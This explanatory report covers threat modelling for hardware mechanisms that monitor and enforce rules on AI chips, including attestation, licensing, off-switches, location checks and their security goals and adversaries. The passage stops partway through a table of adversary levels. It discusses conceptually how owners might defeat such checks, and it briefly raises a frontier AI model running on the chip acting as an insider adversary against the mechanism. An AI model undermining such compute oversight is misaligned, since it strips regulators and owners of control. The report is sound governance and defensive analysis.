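# Threat modelling for hardware that monitors and enforces rules on AI computing

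## The basics of hardware-enabled mechanisms and threat models

A hardware-enabled mechanism (HEM) is a security feature in an AI chip, or in equipment around it, that reports on the chip's use or enforces a rule about it. A threat model is a structured statement of what such a mechanism must protect, from whom, against which attacks and under which assumptions. Interest in HEMs comes mostly from governments that restrict exports of AI chips and want to know where the chips went afterwards, and from people who write rules or treaties about training very large AI models. These rules and treaties require a way to check, from outside, what a company's or a country's computers have been doing.

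Ordinary products already use features of this kind. The iPhone uses one to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses another to check remotely that the chips in its data centres haven't been compromised. Both examples come from *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Data-centre AI chips have many of the same building blocks. Whether these can be relied on to support an export control or a treaty is a much harder question, and threat modelling is the usual way to work on it.

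### Why chips are a point of control

AI chips are easier to regulate than data, algorithms or trained models, which are files that anyone with a copy can duplicate. Chips are physical objects that a government can count, track through customs or stop from being exported. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) on this difference. It adds that very few firms make the chips: TSMC manufactures them, Nvidia designs most of them, and ASML and a handful of others supply the machines for the factories. In 2023, fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced was a high-end data-centre AI chip, so a rule can target these chips without affecting phones and cars.

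*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of 20 proposed mechanisms, bases the case for governing AI through computing power on three properties. Computing power is detectable, because large training runs need buildings that draw a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold the chips. It is also quantifiable, because the number of floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, or FLOP) gives a rough measure of how capable a model is likely to be. Policymakers have already used the last property. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP until a later order revoked it in January 2025. Ansari objects that these rules rely on developers' own figures, which no jurisdiction in the survey has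 an independent technical way to check.

Export controls have a similar gap. In one case that CNAS describes, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre so that inspectors would see them there, and then shipped them to China. The paperwork was in order at the time of sale, but nothing in the chips let the exporter or the US Commerce Department detect that they had moved.

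The argument from scarcity will weaken over time, though. Better algorithms and chips keep reducing the hardware needed for a given capability, so a fixed threshold covers less and less of what it was meant to cover. Large technology companies and AI developers are also starting to design their own chips, which will make the market less concentrated. Ansari repeats an earlier estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip metering, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Ansari argues that manufacturing may not stay concentrated for much longer than that. Meanwhile, the stock of chips without such a mechanism keeps growing.

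### Four families of mechanism

O'Gara and colleagues sort the main proposals into four families. They do not claim the list is complete, but most of the designs under discussion fit into it.

The first mechanism is workload reporting, in which a chip counts the work it has done and signs the total, so that a developer can back up the declared size of a training run. This requires a counter that users cannot reset. Today's chips have performance counters, but these are meant for debugging and users can reset them. More ambitious versions would try to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, or to prove that a developer kept a certain dataset out of a model. The first of these tasks is easier, and Ansari reports that classifiers have recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures, in data centres where nobody was trying to fool them.

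The second family limits how chips are connected. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that exchange data at very high speed, so limiting fast connections effectively limits the size of the model. In the fixed set version, the manufacturer builds a pod whose chips exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. In the adjustable cap version, each chip can connect to a limited number of others, and only a trusted authority can raise the limit. The fixed set is simpler, but chips in large clusters fail fairly often, and they are awkward to replace in a sealed pod.

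Location verification is the type of mechanism closest to becoming law. A server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be, which can be enough to show that it is not in China. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 assessment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), rates timed checks, together with physical inspections to follow up leads, as the most feasible approach, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the shortcomings.

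The idea has reached the US Congress as the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026, which would give the Commerce Secretary one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. That term is broader than HEM because it also covers periodic on-site audits. By mid-November, senators were considering the act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill. It remains unsettled whether the industry could comply. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that staff of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him privately that they could do it, though they put nothing in writing (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker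 Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026).

The last family is licensing, in which the chip needs a licence, a signed message that permits a set amount of work. The chip uses up the licence as it computes, then slows down or stops until the operator obtains another. Intel already sells something similar called Intel On Demand, where customers pay for licences that unlock features of a chip they have bought. An off-switch is the strict version of licensing, in which the chip does nothing useful without a valid licence.

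Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) do not necessarily require new chips. O'Gara and colleagues count a firmware or driver update as a HEM if it builds on security features already in the hardware. They consider approaches that work on existing chips especially valuable because a redesign can take years to reach production.

### Monitoring and enforcement

The four families do two jobs, monitoring and enforcement. Monitoring gives a verifier (a regulator, a treaty body, a chip designer or some other third party) information about the chips. Enforcement changes what the chips can do. Ansari has a separate category for verification, meaning proof that a claim of compliance is true. For a threat model, two categories are more useful because they match the ways a mechanism can fail.

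A monitoring mechanism fails when the verifier believes a false report, such as one that gives too low a count or shows a chip in Singapore when it is somewhere else. A missing report is also a problem, but a less serious one, because the verifier knows it is missing and can send an inspector.

Enforcement can fail because a chip runs when it should not, which worries regulators, or because it stops when it should not, which worries owners. O'Gara and colleagues point out that even rare false alarms add up in a large cluster. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each chip wrongly shut itself down once in a million days of operation, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have a false shutdown about every ten days. Worse, an attacker who found a way to trigger shutdowns on purpose could use the mechanism against the chips' owner. Making a chip quicker to shut down at any sign of trouble reduces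 the first kind of failure but makes the second more likely.

In practice, enforcement usually depends on monitoring. A licence expires when a meter has counted a set amount of work, so if the meter undercounts, the chip runs for too long. A location check is only monitoring until someone programs the chip to switch itself off in forbidden places. After that, a measurement error can shut down an honest user's chip.

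### How a chip proves its identity

Nearly all of these designs depend on the verifier knowing which chip it is talking to. The standard answer uses a pair of mathematically linked numbers, a private key and a public key. Whoever has the private key can produce signatures. Whoever has the public key can check them, but cannot forge them or work back to the private key in any practical amount of time. The exchange goes like this:

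1. A security module inside the chip generates the pair, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. The private key never leaves the chip.
2. The manufacturer or regulator enters *pk* in a registry, next to the identity of that particular chip.
3. When the verifier wants an answer, it picks a nonce *n*, a number that it has never used before and will not use again, and sends it to the chip.
4. The chip joins *n* to its report *m* (a count of operations, say) and computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means that the two are placed end to end.
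5. The verifier looks up *pk* and runs Verify(*pk*, *n* ‖ *m*, *s*). The check succeeds only if *s* came from the matching private key and neither *n* nor *m* has changed since.

The nonce is meant to stop an owner from recording a good answer and replaying it later. Nvidia's system works this way, and the results it returns for a GPU check include a field for the nonce, according to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*.

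A successful check shows only that something holding *sk* received *n* and signed *m*. It does not show that *m* is true, since a secure module will sign a wrong number from a meter that someone has tampered with. It also does not show that *sk* is still in the original chip. If an owner extracts the key and loads it into another device, that device will pass the check too. This is why O'Gara and colleagues prefer keys that the chip generates itself over keys that a factory creates elsewhere and copies in, which means another copy existed for at least a while.

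The chip also has to show what it is running. This starts with the root of trust, the small part of the chip that must work correctly for every other check to be reliable. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues, 2022), a report from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as a starting point "that is implicitly trusted". When the chip powers up, the root of trust computes a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the firmware changes) of the first piece of firmware. That piece then hashes the next one before handing over control, and so on up the chain. NIST calls these hashes measurements. A root of trust in unchangeable hardware is harder to subvert than one in firmware, but the manufacturer cannot patch it if someone finds a flaw, so the advice is to keep it as small as possible.

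Attestation is a signed report from the chip on its identity and the software it has loaded. The verifier compares the measurements in the report with a list of known good values. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that, on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, a root of trust on the die authenticates a key that Nvidia fuses into each GPU, and the chip boots only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

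A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area meant to run code that the machine's operator cannot read or alter, even with administrator rights or debugging tools. In a HEM, a TEE could hold the private key, read the meters and sign the reports, even if the verifier does not trust the machine's owner. But existing TEEs have known weaknesses against people with physical access.

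### What a threat model is

Security engineers commonly organise a threat model around four questions: what the team is building, what could go wrong with it, how the team will respond, and whether it has done "a good job". Adam Shostack introduced these questions in a textbook and explains them again in *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024). The Threat Modeling Manifesto, a statement of principles by a group of practitioners, changes "a good job" to "a good enough job" in *What is threat modeling?*. The second wording is better for HEMs because they cannot provide complete protection, and the disagreement is over how much is sufficient.

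The identity check above is small enough to take through all four questions. The designer is building a system in which a verifier accepts reports from a distant chip. A full answer to the first question would also mark the trust boundaries, the lines where data or commands cross between components that different parties control. Here one boundary runs between the chip and the owner's server, which carries every message to and from the chip. Several things can go wrong. An attacker could, for example, replay an old answer, alter the report as it passes through the server, or steal the key. The nonce protects against replay and the signature against alteration, but neither prevents theft of the key. The answer to the fourth question is therefore "not yet", and the designer returns to the third to consider physical protection for the key.

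It is easy to overlook threats when working only from the four questions, so several established methods exist to make the search more thorough. In asset-centred modelling, analysts list everything worth protecting and then consider what could harm each item. *Hardware Threat Landscape and Good Practice Guide* (2017), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, takes this approach. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat to consider for each part of a system: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying what one did), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). An attack tree has the attacker's goal at its root and the different ways of reaching it at its leaves. The security researcher Bruce Schneier described the method in *Attack Trees* (1999), using the goal of opening a safe as an example. People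 often combine these methods. For instance, *Threat Trees* (2014), an appendix to Shostack's textbook, contains trees for STRIDE threats.

A threat-modelling method borrowed from another field may exclude attacks that matter for hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs). ENISA's guide, which covered products such as phones, cars and medical devices, explicitly left out attacks on the silicon itself and back doors planted during chip design. Those exclusions were reasonable for its readers, but a HEM threat model with the same exclusions would miss much of what a determined government might try.

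### The owner as attacker

Most chip security protects the device owner's secrets from outsiders. O'Gara and colleagues observe that monitoring a chip for compliance implies a different threat model, "in which the users themselves could be attackers". The chip owner keeps the hardware in its own building, with nobody watching. The owner can open the case, cut the power, control every cable, and practise attacks on spare chips for as long as its budget lasts.

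Some existing security hardware already treats the machine's owner as a potential attacker. Many video games use a security chip in the player's own computer to detect cheating. In cloud computing, Nertney and Mandakolathur describe TEEs as protecting customers' data from the owners and operators of the machines. But a cloud company that broke into its customers' TEEs would have a great deal to lose if those customers found out. A government trying to evade a treaty has no such customers, and it may have a very large number of engineers. CNAS says that commercial HEMs are not typically built to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and that they would need significant hardening to do so. A feature's good record in phones or cloud services is therefore weak evidence of how well it would enforce rules on AI computing.

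Owners also have reasons to distrust HEMs. In the 1990s the US National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip, an encryption device with a back door that gave the government access to voice communications. Privacy objections and technical weaknesses kept it from wide use, and O'Gara and colleagues expect people to be just as sceptical of HEMs unless the designs include strong protection against government abuse. A threat model that covers only misconduct by owners would miss a verifier who spies through the reporting channel, or a hacker who steals the verifier's keys and switches off other people's chips.

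The adversary could also be a frontier AI model running on the chip. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that the threat models in existing HEM proposals overlook this insider threat and focus on people who should not have the chip. If the model is the adversary, the chip's owner would presumably want the mechanism to work.

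## Turning a policy rule into security goals and a list of assets

"Stop the misuse of AI chips" is a reasonable aim for a law, but an engineer cannot test a mechanism against it, because a chip's signals don't show whether the work was misuse. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, notes that attestation can show how much computing power a particular model used, but not whether the result was harmful. Before anyone can list attacks, someone has to replace "misuse" with an event that leaves a trace in the hardware, such as a training run above a set size or a chip leaving a particular country.

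A technical rule never exactly matches the policy aim it replaces. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a verifier could establish that a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations and still not know whether the limit addresses the danger that worried policymakers. They treat the choice of technical rule as a separate problem. Threat models usually make the same separation, so a mechanism can meet all its security goals while the policy behind it fails.

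### A quantity, a time limit and a tolerated loss

A testable goal must specify the smallest violation that counts, the time limit for preventing or detecting it, and how often the mechanism may fail.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that puts thousands of small circuits called security blocks into each AI chip. Each block stops a piece of the chip's logic unless the block has recently received a valid licence. The main goal is to prevent unauthorised use of large numbers of chips, which Petrie puts at 10,000 or more. This number helps to show which attacks matter most. An attack that takes weeks of laboratory work on every chip hardly threatens the goal, because few attackers could repeat it 10,000 times. A flaw in the licence check that works on all chips at once would defeat the goal.

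Limiting the number of chips is not enough by itself to limit training runs, though. Suppose that each chip performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100. Then 10,000 chips at full speed perform 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second and reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> in just under 12 days. Real training runs leave much of a chip's capacity unused, so a month might be more realistic. Somebody with 9,000 unlicensed chips could therefore cross the EU threshold within weeks without violating Petrie's goal. Petrie's design is aimed at theft and diversion of chips, not at training thresholds, but a regulator who cares about training runs would have to limit the number of chips multiplied by the time they run.

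Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets a goal with all three numbers. The verifier should catch any training run above *H* operations, within 30 days of its end, with a probability of 90 per cent. In Shavit's scheme each chip occasionally records a fingerprint of the model in its memory, and inspectors examine a random sample of the owner's chips. One chip with a fingerprint from a forbidden run is enough to prove the violation. The required sample follows from the goal:

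1. Let *a* be the number of operations that one chip can perform per day. A run of *H* operations spread over *T* days needs at least *k* = *H*/(*aT*) chips.
2. If the owner has *C* chips, a randomly chosen one took part with probability *k*/*C*.
3. Chips record fingerprints at random times, on average *f* per day. The chance that a chip recorded at least one during a monitoring period of *T*<sub>m</sub> days is 1 − e<sup>−*fT*<sub>m</sub></sup>.
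4. One inspection therefore finds evidence with probability *q* = (*k*/*C*)(1 − e<sup>−*fT*<sub>m</sub></sup>), and *n* inspections all miss with probability of about (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.
5. To catch the run with probability *p*, the verifier needs *n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*)/ln(1 − *q*) inspections, spread over the *T* days of the run.

For an owner with 100,000 H100 chips and a year-long run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, *k* is 314. With one fingerprint every ten days on average, *q* is about 0.3 per cent, and the verifier has to inspect 771 chips a year, or about 63 every 30 days. The result depends heavily on the quantity of computation in the run. The number of inspections rises to 13,300 a year for a run the size of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and falls to 60 a year for a run of about 10<sup>26</sup>. The tolerated loss matters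 less, since a 99 per cent chance of detection needs twice as many inspections as a 90 per cent chance.

Shavit's guarantee covers only runs of at least 2*H* operations. Fingerprints from the first *H* operations do not prove a violation, because the owner could have stopped there and stayed within the rule. A verifier who wants to catch every run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations therefore has to set *H* to half that figure and carry out more inspections.

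The owner's security goals also need a numerical limit on false shutdowns. One every ten days, as in the earlier illustration, would probably be too many for most owners. A limit of one a year across the same 100,000 chips allows one false shutdown per 36.5 million chip-days, which is demanding for any tamper sensor.

### Three tests of a declared workload

In many proposals, the owner first declares what its chips did, and the verifier then checks the declaration. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a company which declares that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs runs only a certain set of finished models. The company keeps a log in which each entry records that a server used model *M* on input *X* at a certain time and produced output *Y*, with hashes in place of the raw data. The verifier has three things to test.

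Accuracy means that the entries are true. The company might report a different model from the one it ran, or overstate the computing power a job used, which would let it hide other work in the difference.

Adherence to policy means that the declared work is allowed. An accurate entry can still describe a forbidden model, or a permitted model without the safeguards the rule requires. The declaration must therefore contain enough detail for the verifier to judge whether the work is allowed.

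Completeness means that the declarations leave out nothing significant. The goal is an upper limit on undeclared computing power, whether the company hid whole chips or only part of the work on known ones. Baker and colleagues similarly separate checks on declared uses from checks for undeclared ones, and divide the latter by whether the data centre is known or hidden. This distinction is useful for threat modelling because a chip-based mechanism provides no information about a data centre full of chips that don't have it.

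The completeness goal also needs a number for the tolerated loss. If the company in the example hides 1 per cent of its capacity, that is the equivalent of 100 GPUs. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each, they would reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 116 days (Gloria Z rounds this to about 100). A total of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is the strict threshold in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. A verifier who accounts for 99 per cent of the work would therefore miss a violation of that treaty in under four months. With a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, the same 1 per cent would take over 30 years to reach it.

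### Export rules, reporting duties and treaties

The same chip feature can serve an export rule, a domestic reporting duty or a treaty, but these have different goals and need different amounts of security.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) divides export verification into end-location (where the chips are), end-user (who has them) and end-use (what they do). Hardware helps most with location. Checks on users rely mostly on company records and ownership data from before the sale, and the method Avellar proposes for end-use compares a customer's declared purpose with its known line of business, without measuring any workload. A hardware goal for an export rule might therefore be to detect, within 30 days and with 90 per cent probability, that more than 100 chips from a shipment have left the approved country. These numbers are invented, but the quantity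 has to be far below Petrie's. The smuggler in the CNAS case moved 2,400 chips through Malaysia, which would be a serious violation of the export rule, yet a goal of 10,000 would not require detecting it.

The 30-day limit is awkward for exports because timed location checks give little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Either the 30 days start when somebody installs the chips, or an inspector has to check on the chips until then. The tolerated loss can be fairly large, though. Avellar argues that a method is worth having if it makes evasion more expensive, even if some smugglers still get through. These methods only detect violations, so the Commerce Department must follow up, and as of July 2026 its export bureau was struggling to carry out its existing checks.

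With a domestic reporting duty, the violation is a missing or false report, and the training run itself may be entirely legal. The mechanism therefore needs to produce an accurate count, but it doesn't need to stop a chip. An off-switch would expose owners to wrongful shutdowns without making any report more accurate. Detection speed also matters less, because a regulator that finds an understated figure six months later can still demand records, impose fines and bring criminal charges. Ansari concludes that domestic rules can mostly rely on what cloud companies already have, such as billing data and checks on customers' identities. These don't cover hardware that a company runs in its own building, so an on-chip meter would add the most there.

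A treaty is much harder to verify, partly because the verifier may be a foreign government or an international body with no power to search premises or prosecute anyone. Baker and colleagues require verification to work even against states that are determined to conceal violations, and to do so without exposing those states' models, data or code. Completeness must hold for a whole country, including its military. Time also matters more, because a state that restrains itself wants to know about a rival's violation before the rival has finished the model. Shavit suggests setting the detection threshold at a fraction of the real limit and inspecting continuously, which increases the number of inspections for the reason given above. Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty needs most, including on-chip metering and hardware off-switches, are also the least developed.

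Holding every HEM to the treaty's requirements would be a mistake, because an export rule could then be delayed for years by the need for security it does not require. Applying an export rule's lower security standard to a treaty is probably more dangerous. If a location check catches commercial smugglers, negotiators may come to see it as proven technology and may then rely on it against an opponent it was never meant to stop.

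How much activity the rule should cover is a separate choice. Shavit made an early case for a narrow scope, limiting the scheme to specialised data-centre chips. Shavit considers it unacceptable to police people's personal computers, which enforcing rules on small-scale AI through hardware would require. Two later proposals are also narrow. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to thousands of AI chips working for several months. O'Gara and colleagues would exempt gaming GPUs and suggest that monitoring may be justified only where the possible harm is too great for any later punishment to be enough.

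The drawback of a narrow scope is that it leaves out small models, which can also be dangerous. Ansari cites work that found significant risks from models well below the usual thresholds. But according to the same work, lowering the thresholds to catch these models would disrupt much harmless academic and business use. The threat model should list the risk from small models as something the mechanism does not protect against, so that nobody later assumes it has been solved.

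### Following the data from chip to verifier

Once the goal is fixed, the asset list can come from following the data and noting everything that has to be right along the way. Take a chip that reports its work and needs licences to keep running:

1. The owner's program runs, and a meter counts the operations. A trust boundary already lies inside the chip, between the parts that the owner programs and the secure module that reads the meter.
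2. The module signs the count and hands the report to the owner's server. This crosses a second boundary, into equipment that the owner fully controls.
3. The report travels across the internet to the verifier, who checks it against the chip registry and the list of approved firmware.
4. A licensing authority, which may be a different organisation from the verifier, signs a new licence and sends it back by the same route.
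5. The chip checks the licence and adds the permitted work to its allowance.

Each item on this route needs some mix of secrecy, integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) and availability (it works when someone needs it). Similar items can need different protection, as the two keys in the example chip do. The chip's own private key must stay secret. The licensing authority's public key can be known to everyone, but the owner must not be able to replace it with a different key and sign their own licences. Petrie's design therefore wires the public key permanently into the circuit, and a thief who dismantles the chip finds no secret that would help to forge a licence.

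The table lists the main assets, including those of the owner.

| Asset | Property it needs | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Device private key | Secrecy, with no copy outside the chip | Another device poses as this chip |
| Firmware | Integrity, and a version without known flaws | The chip signs false reports or ignores its limits |
| Meters | Integrity, with no resets by the owner | The count is too low, and the chip runs past its licence |
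| Counters and clocks | Counters only go up and survive a loss of power; clocks keep the right time | Old licences work again, or expired ones stay valid |
| Reports in transit | Integrity and freshness, plus secrecy for sensitive contents | The verifier accepts an old or altered report, or an outsider reads it |
| Chip registry | Correct and complete entries, with limited access | The verifier overlooks chips, or outsiders learn who owns what |
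| Verifier's servers, including landmark servers | Integrity, accurate timing and availability | False reports pass, or honest chips fail the check |
| Keys that authorise licences | Secrecy and availability | A thief can license any chip, or nobody can license any |
| Owner's models and data | Secrecy and integrity | Rivals steal a model, or someone secretly changes its results |
| Owner's service | Availability | Legitimate work stops |
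| Owner's freedom from surveillance | Reports contain only what the rule requires | The verifier learns about customers, research or military work |

Some of these properties are harder to provide than they look. A counter has to keep its value when the power goes off, so it must write to flash memory, which is too slow and wears out too quickly to record every arithmetic operation. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor with enough charge to save the latest value when the power fails. If the capacitor doesn't work, each power cut can erase up to an hour of the count. For rare events, such as the activation of a licence, the chip could instead burn a fuse each time, which is hard to reverse.

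Clocks matter because an owner could stockpile licences for months while its chips do little, then use them all together for one large run. An expiry date prevents this, but only if the chip knows the date. Designers must also choose what the meter counts. O'Gara and colleagues report an argument for clock cycles, which are easy to track and relatively hard to tamper with, and which follow the number of training operations fairly well. Counting several things, such as cycles, memory transfers and energy, would make the total harder to falsify, but every extra meter is another asset to protect.

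The keys that authorise licences are probably the most valuable items in the table. Petrie considers both theft and deletion. A thief with the keys could issue unlimited licences and bypass the whole system, while somebody who destroyed every copy would permanently disable every chip that depends on them. Backups in several places protect against deletion but also give a thief more places to try. To counter theft, Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft does not unlock them all.

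Availability and enforcement conflict in a similar way over how long a licence lasts. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore a broken connection. But a stolen chip can then run for days as well, so the time limit in the goal should determine the licence's length. In Petrie's design, the allowance also starts at zero whenever a chip powers on, so after a power cut, a data centre needs a new licence for every chip before it can restart, however long the old ones had left. If the network were down too, the owner would have to wait or carry the licences in by hand.

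### What the owner stands to lose

The last three rows belong in the table even if the owner is treated as the suspect, because most owners will be following the rules most of the time, and the mechanism sits in the middle of their most valuable work. Petrie's security goals include protecting owners: nobody should be able to use the security blocks to stop legitimate work, secretly take data from the chip or manipulate its calculations.

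Confidentiality can conflict with monitoring. A detailed record of what the chip did makes a false declaration easier to spot, but it also reveals more about the work. Gloria Z mentions a group of attacks called CounterSEVeillance, in which the attacker infers secrets inside a TEE from the chip's performance counters, because the number of certain operations depends on the data. Counters that the verifier wants for monitoring could therefore leak secrets. O'Gara and colleagues add that leaks, or even the fear of them, could push AI developers to race harder, which is the opposite of what most of these rules are meant to do.

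There is some disagreement about how far good design can reconcile verification with privacy. Gloria Z thinks we may not have to choose between them, because approved software in a TEE could apply safety filters and access controls to every request without anyone collecting users' conversations. Ansari is more pessimistic and holds that every privacy-preserving method weakens verification somewhat. Both could be right about different rules. Checking a limit on total operations requires only one number, which reveals little, while checking a ban on certain training data requires a person or trusted program to look at the data.

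Some designs are meant to keep the checking inside the owner's building. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, adds a separate processor in a secure enclosure that monitors the AI chip and checks whether it follows the rules. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), this processor could sign a certificate that the chip met the rule, and the owner could decide whether to show it to anyone. This would improve secrecy, but under a mandatory rule, refusing to show the certificate would itself look like evidence of guilt, as Shavit says of any owner who won't cooperate with verification.

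Owners also have to think about future rules, because a mechanism that reports one harmless number today could report much more after a firmware update. In the researcher David Dalrymple's original idea for flexHEGs, the rules restricted later rules, so that no update could add a requirement to send information to the authorities. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this idea favourably but concludes that key parts of the full vision are probably infeasible, technically and politically, in the first versions. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a more modest protection, in which chips accept only updates that several countries have approved.

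A mechanism that someone could turn against its owner therefore fails its own threat model. If an outsider can trigger shutdowns, the mechanism has failed its availability goal, just as it fails its enforcement goal when a smuggler runs unlicensed chips. This also undermines the other goals, because an owner who fears sabotage or spying has a good reason to buy other chips or disable the mechanism. Even an honest owner would then have a motive to avoid or disable it, so the verifier would find it harder to tell honest owners from cheats.

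An off-switch is supposed to act against its owner in some cases, so "turned against" has to mean use by the wrong party or for a purpose outside the agreed rule. The goal must therefore state who may stop a chip and on what grounds. Petrie's paper does not cover how authorities decide this, which is reasonable for a circuit design but leaves a gap in the threat model. Shared keys protect owners against one rogue official or one stolen key, but not if all the keyholders agree to cut off a country during a trade dispute. Ansari regards this as the main objection to remote disablement, because the power to switch off chips would give its holder leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

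### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

A dispute in 2025 showed how seriously a government can take this risk. On 31 July, China's internet regulator said it had met Nvidia over "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. According to the regulator's statement, US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips have "location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) reproduced the accusation a week later.

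Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors that would give anyone remote access or control. Its chief security officer then argued publicly that kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

The quoted accusation doesn't include an expert's name or a description of any test. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology, who was sceptical because the announcement gave so little detail. Other readers pointed out that a command for the alleged remote shutdown would have to reach the chip, and a data centre can block outside connections. Petrie makes the same point about chips in shielded or disconnected buildings, so Petrie's design stops when licences run out instead of waiting for an "off" signal. This doesn't prove that the H20 has no hidden functions, but the accusation as published gives little reason to believe that it does.

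The suspicion had some basis, however. US lawmakers were already proposing location checks for exported chips, and Ansari notes that the H100, from the same generation as the H20, has a TEE that could support them. A chip that could support such checks is very different from one with a secret tracker, but a buyer in Beijing can't easily tell which they have, and Nvidia's denial comes from an interested party. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem for TEEs in AI governance, since users cannot inspect the design, supply chain or manufacturing and have to trust the vendor. Open designs for the security-critical parts of a chip already exist and would help, but a buyer would still need a way to check that the factory had followed them.

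## Describing the adversaries

In a threat model, an adversary is any party with a motive to defeat or misuse the mechanism. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), which proposes building rules for AI into chips, uses the word even for a company that is only trying to get round a regulation. The description of an adversary needs to be more specific than "smuggler" or "nation state", because the designer uses it to decide which attacks the mechanism must stop and which are too expensive or too risky for anyone to try.

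### How adversaries differ

Seven properties cover most of what a designer needs to know about an adversary: its money, skill, time, physical access, influence over suppliers, number of chips, and willingness to be caught.

A rich adversary can hire engineers, so money and skill tend to go together, but some skills cannot be bought. For example, Petrie mentions that a government may know secret weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. A state's budget is also a poor guide to what it can do. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how thieves might copy trained AI models, the US research organisation RAND (2024) notes that analysts often judge an attack by what it would cost to develop from scratch. A state that already has the tools and trained staff pays far less for its next attack.

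An adversary's time and number of chips are best considered together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team needs a week in the laboratory to unlock one chip. A hundred such teams would take almost two years to unlock 10,000 chips, and by then newer chips would have made those less valuable. An attack using a software flaw that works on every chip would not have this limit. A large stock also helps with research, because an owner of 50,000 chips can cut up several hundred, while an owner of eight can hardly spare one.

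Adversaries differ in how much physical access they have to the chips. A customer who rents chips from a cloud company can run programs on them but never touches them. A technician in the data centre can move cables or remove a server, and an owner can send a chip to a laboratory. An adversary with influence over suppliers, who can change the chip's design or get a salesperson to falsify the buyer's name, may not need to attack the finished chip.

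Evidence of an attack is useful as a defence only if the adversary wants to avoid being caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong forum essay about verifying AI agreements, argues that even in the worst case, members of an agreement would want to keep their cheating secret. It borrows from cryptography the idea of a covert adversary, who cheats only if the expected gain outweighs the risk of exposure. One clumsy attempt could expose a covert adversary, while an openly hostile one can try again after being detected.

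### Four published schemes

*Secure, Governable Chips* distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. These categories help in choosing a defence. Where inspectors can visit occasionally, CNAS thinks tamper-evident chips, on which any attack leaves permanent traces, could be enough. Where inspectors cannot visit, the chip itself has to withstand attacks, which is much harder to achieve. The labels do not indicate how much money or skill the adversary has, since a covert adversary could be a small company or a superpower.

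RAND's scale is far more specific about resources. It defines five levels of operational capacity (OC) for people trying to steal model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same levels for the theft of research ideas.

| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
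| OC1 | One person with some professional skill | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Criminal hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
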